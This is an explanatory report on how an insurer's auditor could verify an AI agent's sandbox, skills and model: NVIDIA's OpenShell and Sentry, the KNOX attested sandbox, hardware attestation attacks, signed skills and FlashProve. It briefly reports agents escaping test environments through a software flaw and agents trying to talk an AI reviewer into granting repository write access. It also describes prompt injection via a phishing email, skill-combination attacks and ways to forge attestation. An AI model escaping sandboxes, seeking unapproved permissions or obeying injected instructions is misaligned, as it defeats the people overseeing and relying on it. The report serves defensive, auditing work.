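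In September 2026, the chip company NVIDIA released the Open Agent Safety Platform, a set of controls for agents, citing the recent escapes from test environments as a reason. Its two main parts are a software sandbox called OpenShell and a hardware monitor called Sentry. NVIDIA (2026) compares the idea to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating each page instead of trusting its code.

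OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox with kernel-level limits on files and network access. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it, and it withholds the real credentials until a request passes the checks. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that the organisation deploying the agent still has to write the rules.

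Agents on long tasks often need new permissions, and someone has to decide whether to grant them. OpenShell therefore includes a policy prover. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces the method. The prover turns a policy into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them. Suppose the insurer's boundary forbids uploads except to the pages for photographs and estimates, and somebody proposes a rule allowing uploads anywhere on the portal. The solver looks for an action that the new rule permits and the boundary forbids, and it would find one, such as an upload to the page for complete claim files. If no such action exists, the proposed policy stays within the boundary.

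This proof is stronger than any number of spot checks, but it covers only the permissions in the policy as NVIDIA has modelled them. It does not show whether a given server loaded that policy or has a flaw that lets an agent ignore it.

NVIDIA has also tested how OpenShell handles requests for new permissions. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, the company ran ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions in which agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository. Another AI system reviewed the policy changes they proposed and, in 416 decisions, wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

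The result supports having a second check behind an AI reviewer, since the reviewer did make a mistake. But the vendor ran the test itself, with nine hours of sessions and one target. It's unclear whether OpenShell rejected the proposal because it would have allowed writing or because it was malformed. If it was rejected for being malformed, a well-formed proposal with the same permission might have passed. The agents were also trying to get a permission through persuasion, which is a different problem from escaping through a software flaw, as OpenAI's agents did. The tests by Pirch and colleagues are more independent, but they covered an NVIDIA product from earlier in the year, and NVIDIA may have fixed what they found.

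Sentry is meant for cases where the software sandbox fails. It runs on the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. In NVIDIA's own server design, this processor sits between the agent and its model, so Sentry can watch the agent without relying on the computer that runs it, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. It is an optional part of a reference design and works only on supported hardware.

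An agent that took over the server would still be monitored by Sentry, which runs on another chip, but the hosting company would own both chips and could configure them. Sentry's records would therefore give an auditor much better evidence that the agent hadn't tampered with its log than that the hosting company had loaded the right limits. To check the limits, an outsider would need signed measurements of the policy and of the software on both chips. Some of the parts for this exist. Red Hat offers a preview of containers that run under NVIDIA's confidential computing, and is working on adding OpenShell to its platform.

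### KNOX: a sandbox that signs its decisions

KNOX, a research prototype, comes closer to providing evidence that an outsider can check. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) designed it for regulators who want to test an agent without seeing the developer's model weights.

KNOX splits the agent's work between two models. A planner reads the user's request and writes an ordered list of tool calls. An executor carries them out, and only the executor reads outside material such as emails and web pages, which may contain malicious instructions. Both models run inside a TEE with a checking program called the reference monitor. The TEE consists of a virtual machine isolated by Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The host's operating system is outside the TEE.

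For every request, the planner's output becomes a manifest, in effect a sandbox profile for one task. In one example, the manifest allows the agent to summarise a spreadsheet and then email an auditor, within eight turns. The manifest also contains resource limits and the permitted system calls and file paths. When the executor proposes an action, the monitor compares that action's hash with the hash of the planned action at that position. Changing the email's recipient would change the hash, so the monitor would block the action.

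KNOX signs a statement at each stage. The first ties the manifest to the user's request, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive manifest. Others tie each model output to the input and the hash of the model's weights. Each monitor decision is likewise tied to the action and the rules the monitor checked. KNOX also signs statements for an early stop, for the division of work among several agents, and for the verdicts of another model that judges whether a disclosure complies with privacy law.

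To join these records, KNOX uses a chain much like the one in a TPM register. If mᵢ is the hash of record i and seqᵢ is its number in the sequence, then

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

At the end of the run, the hardware signs the final value and a hash of how the records branch. Anyone could compute a consistent chain for an invented run, so only the hardware's signature ties the chain to this TEE.

KNOX adds little running time because one hardware signature, which takes about 4 milliseconds, covers the whole chain. It signs the individual records with a key that it creates inside the TEE at the start, and each of these signatures takes about 0.1 milliseconds. With all checks switched on, KNOX added between 0.023% and 0.083% to the agent's running time in single-agent tasks, and at most 0.419% in tasks with several agents. These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, which Duddu and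 colleagues put at less than 7% from earlier benchmarks, and the initial hashing of the model weights, which KNOX does once.

In tests with 40 simulated services, the monitor blocked every attempted departure from the planned tool calls and allowed every planned one, as an exact comparison of hashes should. A more informative test used 100 attempts to make forbidden system calls. The monitor alone stopped 74%. It caught every call that passed through it but only 48% of those that a tool made while already running, which the monitor cannot see. With filters added in the kernel, the system stopped all 100.

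Those filters are therefore essential, but the hardware report does not cover them. Intel's chip measures the operating system when the virtual machine starts, while KNOX creates the filters later, for each request. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the report alone cannot show that the filters were installed. The signed manifest contains the rules the filters should have applied. In terms of the four claims, KNOX has strong evidence that the profile existed but lacks direct evidence that the machine loaded the kernel rules. The researchers propose extending a register with a hash of the filters when they are applied, but leave this to future work.

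This makes one of their suggestions about the OpenAI incident too optimistic. They write that a verifier could use KNOX's records to confirm that the kernel enforced a ban on network access. That claim would be much better supported with the proposed addition. OpenAI's agents also needed some network access to install packages, so a complete ban was not possible. In the published example, the manifest permits the system calls for network connections but has no list of addresses for the kernel to enforce, so a tool that an attacker had taken over might connect to a different address.

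The insurer's upload would have been a harder case for KNOX than a hijacked email. If the plan had been to send only the photographs and the estimate, the monitor would have blocked the complete claim file. But if the planner had interpreted "the claim documents" as the whole file, the upload would have matched the plan, and only the privacy judge could have blocked it. In the tests, that judge blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the three executor models and 81.8% of those by the third. It also blocked 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures.

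### Can someone forge the hardware's report?

All this evidence depends on a secret key inside a chip that the hosting company holds. Since late 2025, researchers have published several attacks on confidential computing that rely on physical access to the server. Duddu and colleagues cite three of them, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, but exclude physical attacks from those KNOX is meant to withstand.

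WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM all use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores there, but in the affected systems the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded this traffic and worked out secrets from the repeated values. WireTap broke Intel's older SGX technology on servers, and TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, a newer generation of memory, and to the current Intel and AMD systems for protecting virtual machines. Battering RAM uses a cheap interposer to redirect memory addresses while the machine is running, and it affects both Intel's SGX and AMD's equivalent.

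The most serious consequence for an auditor is the theft of attestation keys. An attacker with a key from a genuine Intel processor can sign a report that contains any measurement. A hosting company could therefore present the correct hash for version 7 of the insurer's profile while running the agent without a sandbox. TEE.fail shows that stolen Intel keys also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, because an attacker can make an unprotected AI workload appear protected. NVIDIA's graphics processors sign their own reports, but a verifier also needs the Intel processor's report to know that the graphics processor is attached to a protected machine.

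Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks on its confidential computing. These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's staff and fears hackers or other customers. They are much less reassuring for the insurer, who counts the machine's owner among the suspects. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX's guarantees would hold against these attacks only after manufacturers add defences. They also leave unresolved attacks that need no physical access, in which someone who controls the host infers secrets from a program's timing.

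Hardware reports can still be useful despite these attacks, which require someone to open the server and install equipment with the intent to deceive. In an ordinary dispute about a wrongly configured sandbox, the hosting company is more likely to have loaded an old profile by mistake, which a valid report would reveal. If the sums at stake make fraud plausible, the insurer can ask for servers in a building that another company controls, so that the firm running the sandbox has no physical access to them.

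Collecting the evidence early also helps. If the repair firm sent a nonce before accepting the upload and kept the signed reply, the hosting company could have forged that reply only with a key it had already stolen. If the company first produces a report after the dispute has begun, it has had much more time to prepare a forgery.

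## What can a skill's author prove about its scope?

If the hosting company can show that its sandbox worked, it may blame the repair skill for telling the agent to send too much. The software firm that wrote the skill might reply that the skill needs only the photographs and the estimate. The firm can sign the skill together with a statement of its scope, meaning the files, tools, network addresses and credentials it uses. Like any signed text, the statement could still be wrong.

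### What a skill package holds

A skill is a folder of files. Agent Skills' *Specification*, an open format that several agents support, requires only one of them, SKILL.md, and allows scripts, reference documents and anything else beside it. Version 2.3 of the repair skill might consist of a small script and this SKILL.md:

```
---
name: arrange-repair
description: Sends claim documents to a repair firm.
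metadata:
  version: "2.3"
allowed-tools: Read Upload
---
Find the claim documents for the damaged car.
If a photograph is over 5 MB, run scripts/shrink_photos.py.
Upload the documents to the repair firm's portal.
```

The header between the dashed lines must contain a name and a description, and the other fields are optional. (Read and Upload are tools that the harness provides.) The instructions come below the header, and the format sets no rules for them.

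At the start, the agent's prompt contains only the name and description of each installed skill. The agent loads a skill's full instructions when it decides to use that skill, and opens scripts and other files as needed. *skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that a skill the user installed once and forgot can still influence the agent, because its description is in every prompt. An auditor therefore needs a list of all installed skills, including those the agent never used.

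The script is much easier to limit than the instructions. An analysis program can list most of the operations in shrink_photos.py, and the kernel can block any that the sandbox forbids. But no program can determine which files "the claim documents" refers to, because that depends on how the model interprets the phrase. One model might choose the photographs and the estimate, while another might send the whole claim file. The same model might choose differently after reading a different request.

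Instructions are also hard to police because, as Phan (2026) argues in *The Skill Ceiling*, a skill file and a malicious instruction hidden in a document are both text that the model reads and may obey. Training a model to ignore instructions in files would therefore make it worse at using skills, unless something outside the text shows which instructions to trust. A signature that the harness checks before loading the skill could do that.

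### From the author to the running agent

NVIDIA already signs some of its skills. According to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the publisher scans and reviews the skill, then signs the whole folder and adds the signature as a separate file. The user checks the signature against the installed folder. In strict mode, the check fails if anyone has changed a file or added one.

NVIDIA describes its skill signing as a public experiment. The sample command in its announcement makes the checker ignore unsigned files, so somebody could add a page of instructions to the skill's folder and the check would still pass. NVIDIA's documentation recommends strict mode for production.

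Many skills have no such protection. The Agent Skills format has no field for a signature or a hash. In March 2026, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, copied skills from its public marketplace, ClawHub, without checking signatures or comparing hashes.

The repair skill could change at several points between the author and the agent. The right-hand column draws mainly on the weaknesses described in *skills registry threat models*.

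| Stage | Who could sign what | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The author publishes the skill | The author signs the folder | The author misdescribes the skill, or a thief publishes from the author's account |
| A marketplace lists it | The marketplace signs the hash it received | The listing points to the latest files in the author's repository, so "version 2.3" can change; a new owner may take over the name |
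| The insurer installs it | The insurer signs the hash it approved | The installer records the name and version but not the hash, or updates the skill without asking |
| The skill installs other software | The authors of that software sign their packages | The skill asks for the newest version, which may differ next week |
| The agent uses the skill | The hosting company's server signs a measurement | The skill fetches further instructions from a web page that somebody else controls |

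Dependencies, the other software that a skill installs, are a particularly common weakness. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Of the 2,871 that listed dependencies, 2,830 did not fix the version of at least one. The hash of such a skill's folder could match the approved value while the agent ran code that nobody at the insurer had seen.

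### Three meanings of scope

"Scope" can mean what the author declares, what an assessor infers from the package, or what the runtime (the harness and sandbox together) permits. These can all differ, as they do for the repair skill under the previous section's sandbox profile.

| Meaning of scope | The repair skill | Who can sign it |
|---|---|---|
| What the author declares | Use the Read and Upload tools | The software firm |
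| What an assessor infers | Read files, upload files and run a program; the choice of files is open | The assessor |
| What the runtime permits | Read one claim, upload to two pages of the portal, start no programs | The hosting company, ideally with a hardware measurement |

The software firm did not declare that the skill runs a program, and the sandbox would block the program anyway. If the firm signs its declaration, it takes responsibility only for the top row. It does not control the runtime. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw marketplace, notes that the same skill text can give an agent different powers on different hosts.

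The Agent Skills format defines the experimental allowed-tools field as a list of tools that a skill may use without further approval. The name adds to the confusion because it suggests a limit. Pandey and colleagues report that in at least one major agent, listing a tool removes the request for confirmation but leaves every other tool available. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tools, but the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, doesn't read it. So a repair firm that saw "Read Upload" in a signed header would learn little about what the agent could do.

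### How accurate are the declarations?

Pandey and colleagues measured the gap between what skill authors declare and what their packages can do. In July and August 2026 they scanned 3,947 skills from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills and the unused ones. A language model read every file in each package and listed the capabilities it found evidence for. An agent then ran all but three skills in a sandbox that recorded its processes, tool calls and network traffic. In most cases, a model from a different company judged the record.

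The analysis of the files found that half of the skills could run shell commands, about 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access credentials. Few authors declared any of this, and only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any tools.

Of those 770 declarations, 457 (59%) left out something the package could do and 304 (39%) listed something it did not need. 157 did both, and only 166 matched the package. The researchers did not count undeclared access to credentials as an error, because the format has no way to declare it.

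Earlier studies found that developers of phone apps and browser extensions usually asked for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between apps and skills to enforcement. A phone blocks an app from using a permission it has not requested, so developers request extra ones, but a skill can use tools that its author never listed. Leaving out a tool misleads a reviewer, though the agent may still ask the user before using it. Listing an unnecessary tool can be worse, because the agent can then use it without asking.

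The sandbox runs give only weak support for these figures. Of the 770 skills, 91 visibly used a capability that the format can express, and 54 of those used one they had not declared. But most skills ran only once, with no comparison run without the skill, so the agent might have done some of these things anyway. A single run also misses a lot. For example, some packages contained a script that changes the agent's permanent settings, but the agent never ran it because no instruction mentioned it.

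Most of the evidence therefore comes from a model's reading of the files. If the model wrongly identified abilities that packages lacked, accurate declarations would have looked incomplete. Metano Labs built the scanner and employs several of the researchers, and nobody independent has checked the results. The finding that few authors declare anything is more reliable, because it only requires counting the headers.

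*Trust No Skill*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports an even larger gap. The team compared the description of each skill on OpenClaw's marketplace with its code and instructions across 29 types of capability. Of 49,943 skills, 80.0% had at least one mismatch. This figure is not directly comparable with the 59%, because it covers skills with no formal tool list and counts mismatches in both directions.

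Unit 42 attributes 81.1% of the mismatches it classified to oversights such as poor documentation, and the other 18.9% to hostile intent. It places 5.0% of all skills in a top-risk group because they combine several steps into an attack, for example reading a password and then sending it elsewhere. Another 16.8% have mismatches that look hostile but do not form a multi-step attack.

That makes roughly 22% of skills with signs of hostile intent, whereas Pandey and colleagues found some sign of a threat in only 3.6% of their skills from the same marketplace. Differences in samples and dates probably don't explain the whole gap. Pandey and colleagues also had people read 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had called harmless, and the readers found no missed threats. This favours the lower figure, at least for skills of middling popularity. Unit 42 calls its flagged skills candidates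 for review, and it never ran them. An auditor shouldn't conclude from a mismatch alone that the author meant harm.

### Asking someone other than the author

Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor should write the profile of a skill's capabilities. The assessor would examine a particular version, list its capabilities with evidence for each, state what remains uncertain, and sign the profile together with the package's hash. Their made-up example, which resembles the insurer's case, is a skill whose script reads a report, takes an access token from the computer's settings and sends the report to an outside service. According to the profile, a reviewer should check how sensitive the report is and whether the destination is authorised.

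The researchers have not built or tested this scheme. It would remove the skill author's conflict of interest, but the assessor could still misread the instructions. When the researchers scanned 89 cases a second time, only 84% got the same verdict, although the disagreements were mostly about skills that already looked suspicious. A signed profile should therefore name the method and the model that produced it.

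The assessor should also say which risks it tested. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) describes a tool that searches a skill package for 21 kinds of risk, then builds a test for each one it finds to see whether an agent would act on it. The tool rated more than 7% of 226 prominent skills as risky. Some agents refuse dangerous instructions that others follow, so a test result applies only to the agent tested.

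### Verification levels

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes rules for how a harness could use an assessor's findings to decide which actions need a person's approval. Every skill would carry a signed manifest with its version, signer, security classification, capabilities and one of four verification levels. The levels matter for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

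| Level | Basis | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody has checked the skill's behaviour | A person decides on each one |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of capabilities | The harness approves those on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | As for Declared, but the harness compares its log with the actual changes and stops if they differ |
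| Formal | A program has proved that the skill stays within its list | As for Tested |

A skill is "Declared" only after a signer whom the operator trusts has examined it. An author filling in a header isn't enough, and a signature alone leaves the skill at Unverified. Metere uses levels because people who must approve every action soon approve them all without looking.

Before the agent reads any outside text, the harness checks the manifest, the signature and whether this signer may grant this level. It then freezes the set of skills. The agent can't raise a skill's level during the session, and any attempt to edit a skill needs approval and is logged. An approved edit creates a new skill, which somebody must verify before the next session. Metere says in one passage that the harness refuses actions missing from the list, but in another that it may pass them to a person.

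For the Tested level, let D be the set of changes that actually happened and S the set of actions that the log records as approved and completed. The skill passes if D = S when entries are compared only by action type and target. It would therefore fail if a deletion were missing from the log or if the log contained an invented entry.

Metere ran 27,000 simulations, most of them with a deliberate fault, and the comparison made no mistakes. This was expected, because the faults were of exactly the four kinds that the rule defines. The comparison can't detect the wrong content sent to the right place. If the insurer's agent had approval to upload to the repair firm's portal and made one upload there, D would equal S whether the upload contained photographs or a medical report.

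The Formal level does not exist in practice yet. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) outlines how a skill could come with proofs that the harness rechecks at start-up, so the harness does not have to trust whoever produced them. Such proofs would probably work better for scripts than for a phrase like "the claim documents".

### Measuring every skill at the start of a session

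A signed manifest describes one skill, but the agent may have twenty. *Who Governs the Machine?* proposes fixing the complete set of skills and tools when a session starts and including it in the hardware's measurement. The repair firm could then check from one report that the agent had version 2.3 of the repair skill and no skills outside the approved set. The proposal is explicitly speculative and works only if the set doesn't change during the session.

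*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar check in software. The check lists the identifier, version and content hash of every skill in a fixed layout, then hashes the list with SHA-256. The agent's certificate contains the approved hash of the list, and the agent loses access if the current hash differs. But for closed-source tools, the list contains only a hash of the public description, so the supplier could change the code without changing the list's hash.

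Because agents load skills in stages, the platform would have to measure every file at the start, including those the agent might open later, and then prevent changes to them. The measurement would not cover text that a skill fetches from the web. The report also would not show that the skills were suitable for the task or free of flaws, so its value would depend on how carefully somebody had examined them before approving their hashes.

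### Two harmless skills

Even a careful examination of each skill can miss a danger that arises when an agent has several. Suppose the insurer installs one skill that reads claim files and summarises them, and another that posts updates to a website. The insurer's rule is that no skill may both read files and send data out. If C(A) is the set of things that skill A can do, then

C(A) = {read files}  
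C(B) = {send data}  
C(A) ∪ C(B) = {read files, send data}

Each skill passes the rule on its own, but an agent that has both breaks it. Asked to "summarise the claim and update the repair firm", the agent could read the medical report with the first skill and post its contents with the second. Both signatures would be valid and both declarations accurate. Neither package contains the connection between the two skills, because the model makes it while working.

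*Runaway Reaction* (2026) states formally that every skill in a safe combination is itself safe, but that individually safe skills can be unsafe together, because combining them adds possibilities that none has alone. A scanner that examines one skill at a time cannot detect those possibilities.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such combinations are. The researchers took 651 ClawHub skills that individually broke none of their ten rules and scanned all 211,575 possible pairs. The scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs, but after language models and a person had reviewed 200 examples, the researchers estimated that only about 18% of these flags were real risks. That would still mean thousands of risky pairs in one marketplace, though few users would install both skills in most of these pairs.

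Whether a risky pair leads to harm depends heavily on the model. In one test, the researchers asked models to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 at least began the download in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after downloading, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a comparison that kept the request the same and changed only the skills, models complied most often when no skills were installed, so skills could not have caused that compliance.

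Other experiments give stronger evidence that the combination of skills is at fault. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), attacks almost never succeeded when the agent had only one of two skills, but succeeded in about a third of attempts when it had both. The rate varied widely between models, and attacks on DeepSeek-V4 succeeded more than 90% of the time. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes an agent with one skill that reads email and another that sends it. A phishing email asked the agent to forward messages about an audit, and the agent did so. When the researchers removed the sending skill, the attack failed because the agent could no longer send anything.

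These results are compatible if what matters is whether the second skill adds an ability the agent would otherwise lack. The insurer's auditor would then have to compare the skills with the tools the agent already had, as well as with each other.

Checking the combined abilities of all installed skills is easy with the full list. But a ban on reading and sending would block the insurer's legitimate work, since the agent has to read photographs and upload them. The rule has to specify which data may go where, and the sandbox can enforce part of it by limiting the files and destinations available to the agent. The software firm can't write that rule when it publishes the repair skill, because it doesn't know what else the insurer will install. The insurer and the hosting company have the full list of skills, and a measurement from the start of the session would give it to an auditor.

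## What can a model provider prove about which model answered?

Which files count as "the claim documents" depends on which model interprets the phrase. If the AI company changed its model in the week of the upload, the approved skill could have started producing different results without any change to the skill or the sandbox. The insurer sees only the product name it pays for. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two ways that name could mislead a customer: a routing service may secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker may tamper with the reply in transit.

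### What can change behind the name

A model's name covers at least six layers, and each can change while the name stays the same.

| Layer | What it is | A change that leaves the name as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | The label in the price list | The provider points the name to a newer release |
| Dated version | A label for one particular release | The provider puts the label on a different file, by mistake or to save money |
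| Weights | The exact numbers that training produced | The provider sends some requests to a smaller model when its servers are busy |
| Numerical precision | How many bits the server uses for each number | The provider rounds 16-bit weights to 4 bits |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model and group requests together | An update drops the start of long conversations or adds numbers in a different order |
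| Sampling settings | The rule for choosing each word from the model's scores | The provider allows more randomness |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists many of these changes as ways for a provider to save money, along with using a cheaper system prompt, giving the model less time to reason, and reusing a stored answer to somebody else's similar question. Song considers each of them undetectable from the text alone if the provider does it rarely enough.

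A hash of the weights file would reveal only some of these changes. Rounding the weights produces a new file with a new hash, but updating the serving software doesn't change the file, so the hash stays the same.

Changing a model's numerical precision can greatly alter individual answers while barely affecting average quality. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted the open model Qwen2.5-32B from 16-bit arithmetic to whole numbers. The two versions agreed on the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at only 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. But when Solberg converted two related models in the same way, their scores on two standard exams stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A company that monitors only exam scores could therefore miss a change that affected what the agent did on a particular occasion.

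The software and text around the model also affect its behaviour. OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt made a model far less likely to attack infrastructure.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Resending the afternoon's request is a poor way for the insurer's auditor to test the model, because the same model can give two different answers to the same request.

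Some of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate. The model scores every possible next token, and the server usually picks at random among the high-scoring ones. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the server always takes the highest-scoring token, which should make the answers repeatable. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers still vary at temperature zero, both on commercial services and with open-source serving programs on a user's own hardware.

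The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers normally store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In a common format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Solberg notes that a model's calculations can give different results depending on which low-level routine the server uses and how many requests it processes together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and every later token builds on that choice. The insurer's agent might therefore have answered differently if the server had been processing fewer requests.

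### Four kinds of evidence

The auditor could look for four kinds of evidence about the model.

| Method | What stays secret | Main cost | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | The weights | Almost none | A false or mistaken statement by the provider |
| TEE with measured weights | The weights, and potentially the request | Slightly slower service, special hardware | Forged hardware reports, flaws in approved software, anything left unmeasured |
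| Cryptographic proof | The weights, if the system is built to hide them | Tens of times the computing work | Whatever the proved statement leaves out |
| Statistical test | The weights | Many test requests | Rare substitution, and the origin of any single reply |

**A signed statement** is the easiest to provide. With each reply, the AI company signs a record containing the model version, the time, and hashes of the request and reply.

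This works well against a dishonest intermediary. A routing service that used another model could not produce the AI company's signature, and nobody could alter the reply afterwards without invalidating the signature. It does little against a dishonest AI company because, as Song objects, the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. An honest company can also sign the wrong version by mistake, for example if its software copies the version from a settings file while the server has loaded a different one.

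**A trusted execution environment (TEE)** lets a verifier check a measurement instead of taking the company's word. The AI company first publishes the hash of the approved weights. Software inside the TEE then hashes the weights it loads and creates a signing key, as KNOX does. The hardware signs a report that covers the software, the hash of the weights and the matching public key. Once a verifier has accepted the report, any reply signed with that key must have come from the measured server.

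The customer learns the hash but not the weights. The customer can also encrypt a request so that only the TEE can read it. Song cites an earlier study in which the protection reduced an NVIDIA H100's output by 2.9% when the GPU handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one at a time.

The signature now depends on the chip's manufacturer and on nobody having stolen a key through a physical attack. Song adds that the method ties a provider to particular hardware and does not extend to TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips of Google and Amazon. The report may also omit settings the server receives later, such as the temperature or system prompt. If a flawed update to the serving software is on the approved list, servers running it will still produce valid reports.

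### FlashProve: how to prove a computation

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust either the provider or the chip. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It produces a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone can check without repeating the computation or learning the secret data behind it. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token.

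Proof systems of this kind work with exact whole numbers, so FlashProve uses an integer version of the model. According to Solberg, it started from a 4-bit version that someone outside Meta published, and it uses tables for the steps that ordinary whole-number arithmetic cannot express. The process then has three stages.

1. **The commitment.** The provider encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code, which adds so much redundancy that changing one weight changes most of the encoded values. It hashes the values, then hashes the hashes together until a short fingerprint remains. This fixes the weights without revealing them.
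2. **The proof.** After the service has answered a request, a separate program runs the integer model on the text, records the intermediate results and proves that they follow from the committed weights.
3. **The check.** The customer compares the proof with the fingerprint, the request and the reply. An ordinary processor is enough.

The second stage relies on a principle that a small example can illustrate. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that AB = C, where

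A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), C = (19 22 / 43 51)

and the slash separates the rows. The last entry of C should be 50. A checker can detect the error without multiplying A by B. It chooses a random column of numbers r, say (1, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Here Br = (23, 31), so A(Br) = (85, 193), but Cr = (85, 196). For large matrices this takes far less work than the full multiplication, and if the checker draws r from a huge range, a wrong C almost never passes.

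FlashProve's checks are more elaborate because the customer must not see the weights, but they also rest on random tests that a false result would almost certainly fail. The provider must fix its results before it learns which tests it will face. FlashProve ensures this by hashing what the provider has already committed to and using the output as the tests' random numbers, so the customer doesn't need to send any.

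Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that making the commitment takes about 39 minutes and that each commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The limit exists because each proof reveals a few of the encoded values, and the random padding that hides the weights can protect only a limited number of them.

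Each request of 1,024 tokens needs a proof of 18.78 MB. Checking the proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one. An agent calls its model repeatedly during a task, and thirty such calls would require about 560 MB of proofs.

The provider has to do much more computation. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that one H100 proved about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24, but only 17 per second for a single request, which would take about a minute. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as processing the same text with an ordinary serving program, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. The serving program was reading the text as a prompt, which is faster per token than writing a reply, so the overhead for a complete conversation would probably be smaller.

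Even so, FlashProve is a large advance on earlier systems. One of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which describes Anthropic's technical report.

### What a FlashProve proof covers

By default, a proof covers a single token. According to Solberg, it shows that the committed model would choose that token next, given the text before it. A reply from another model could pass that check if both models would choose the same token. An optional setting checks every token but accepts some that the model did not rank first. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that checking all the tokens made no measurable difference to speed, so the default does not seem intended to save time.

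Neither setting checks the random choice of tokens in ordinary sampling. Solberg also notes that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply. The limit of 1,024 tokens would rule out most agent work, since the instructions and one claim file could easily exceed it.

The customer also needs a trustworthy source for the fingerprint. Ticong warns against accepting it from the service being checked, which could commit to a cheap model and then prove every reply correctly. Song describes an attack, Hollow-LLM, in which a model has the advertised size but many of its weights are zeros or simple patterns, so it needs much less computation. Its proofs would be valid because the replies do come from the committed weights. An outside evaluator who tested the model would have to vouch for its fingerprint, much as somebody has to vouch for a sandbox's reference values.

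FlashProve creates its proofs after the replies. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes that a tampered reply can therefore arrive before anyone detects the problem. But proving things later could help an auditor who arrives a month after an upload. A TEE cannot produce a fresh report about a past state, whereas a provider can prove an old computation at any time if it still has the committed weights and somebody kept the exact text. The proof would show what the committed model produces from that text, but not that the provider's servers ran that model on the day.

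The model's weights stay hidden, but its architecture is visible. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that the time needed to make a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk the prototype doesn't address.

FlashProve itself could also contain errors. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol is sound and to write a slow reference checker. The faster checker for daily use has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

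### Why 192 ordinary replies failed the exact test

The integer model creates a practical problem because commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers took 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference and compared each token with the integer model's first choice. No reply matched at every position, according to Ticong. The researchers only scored the replies and did not run the full cryptographic check.

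This is roughly what one should expect if nobody has substituted anything. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. Suppose the lower figure applied to a reply of 100 tokens and each position were independent. The chance of a complete match would be

0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

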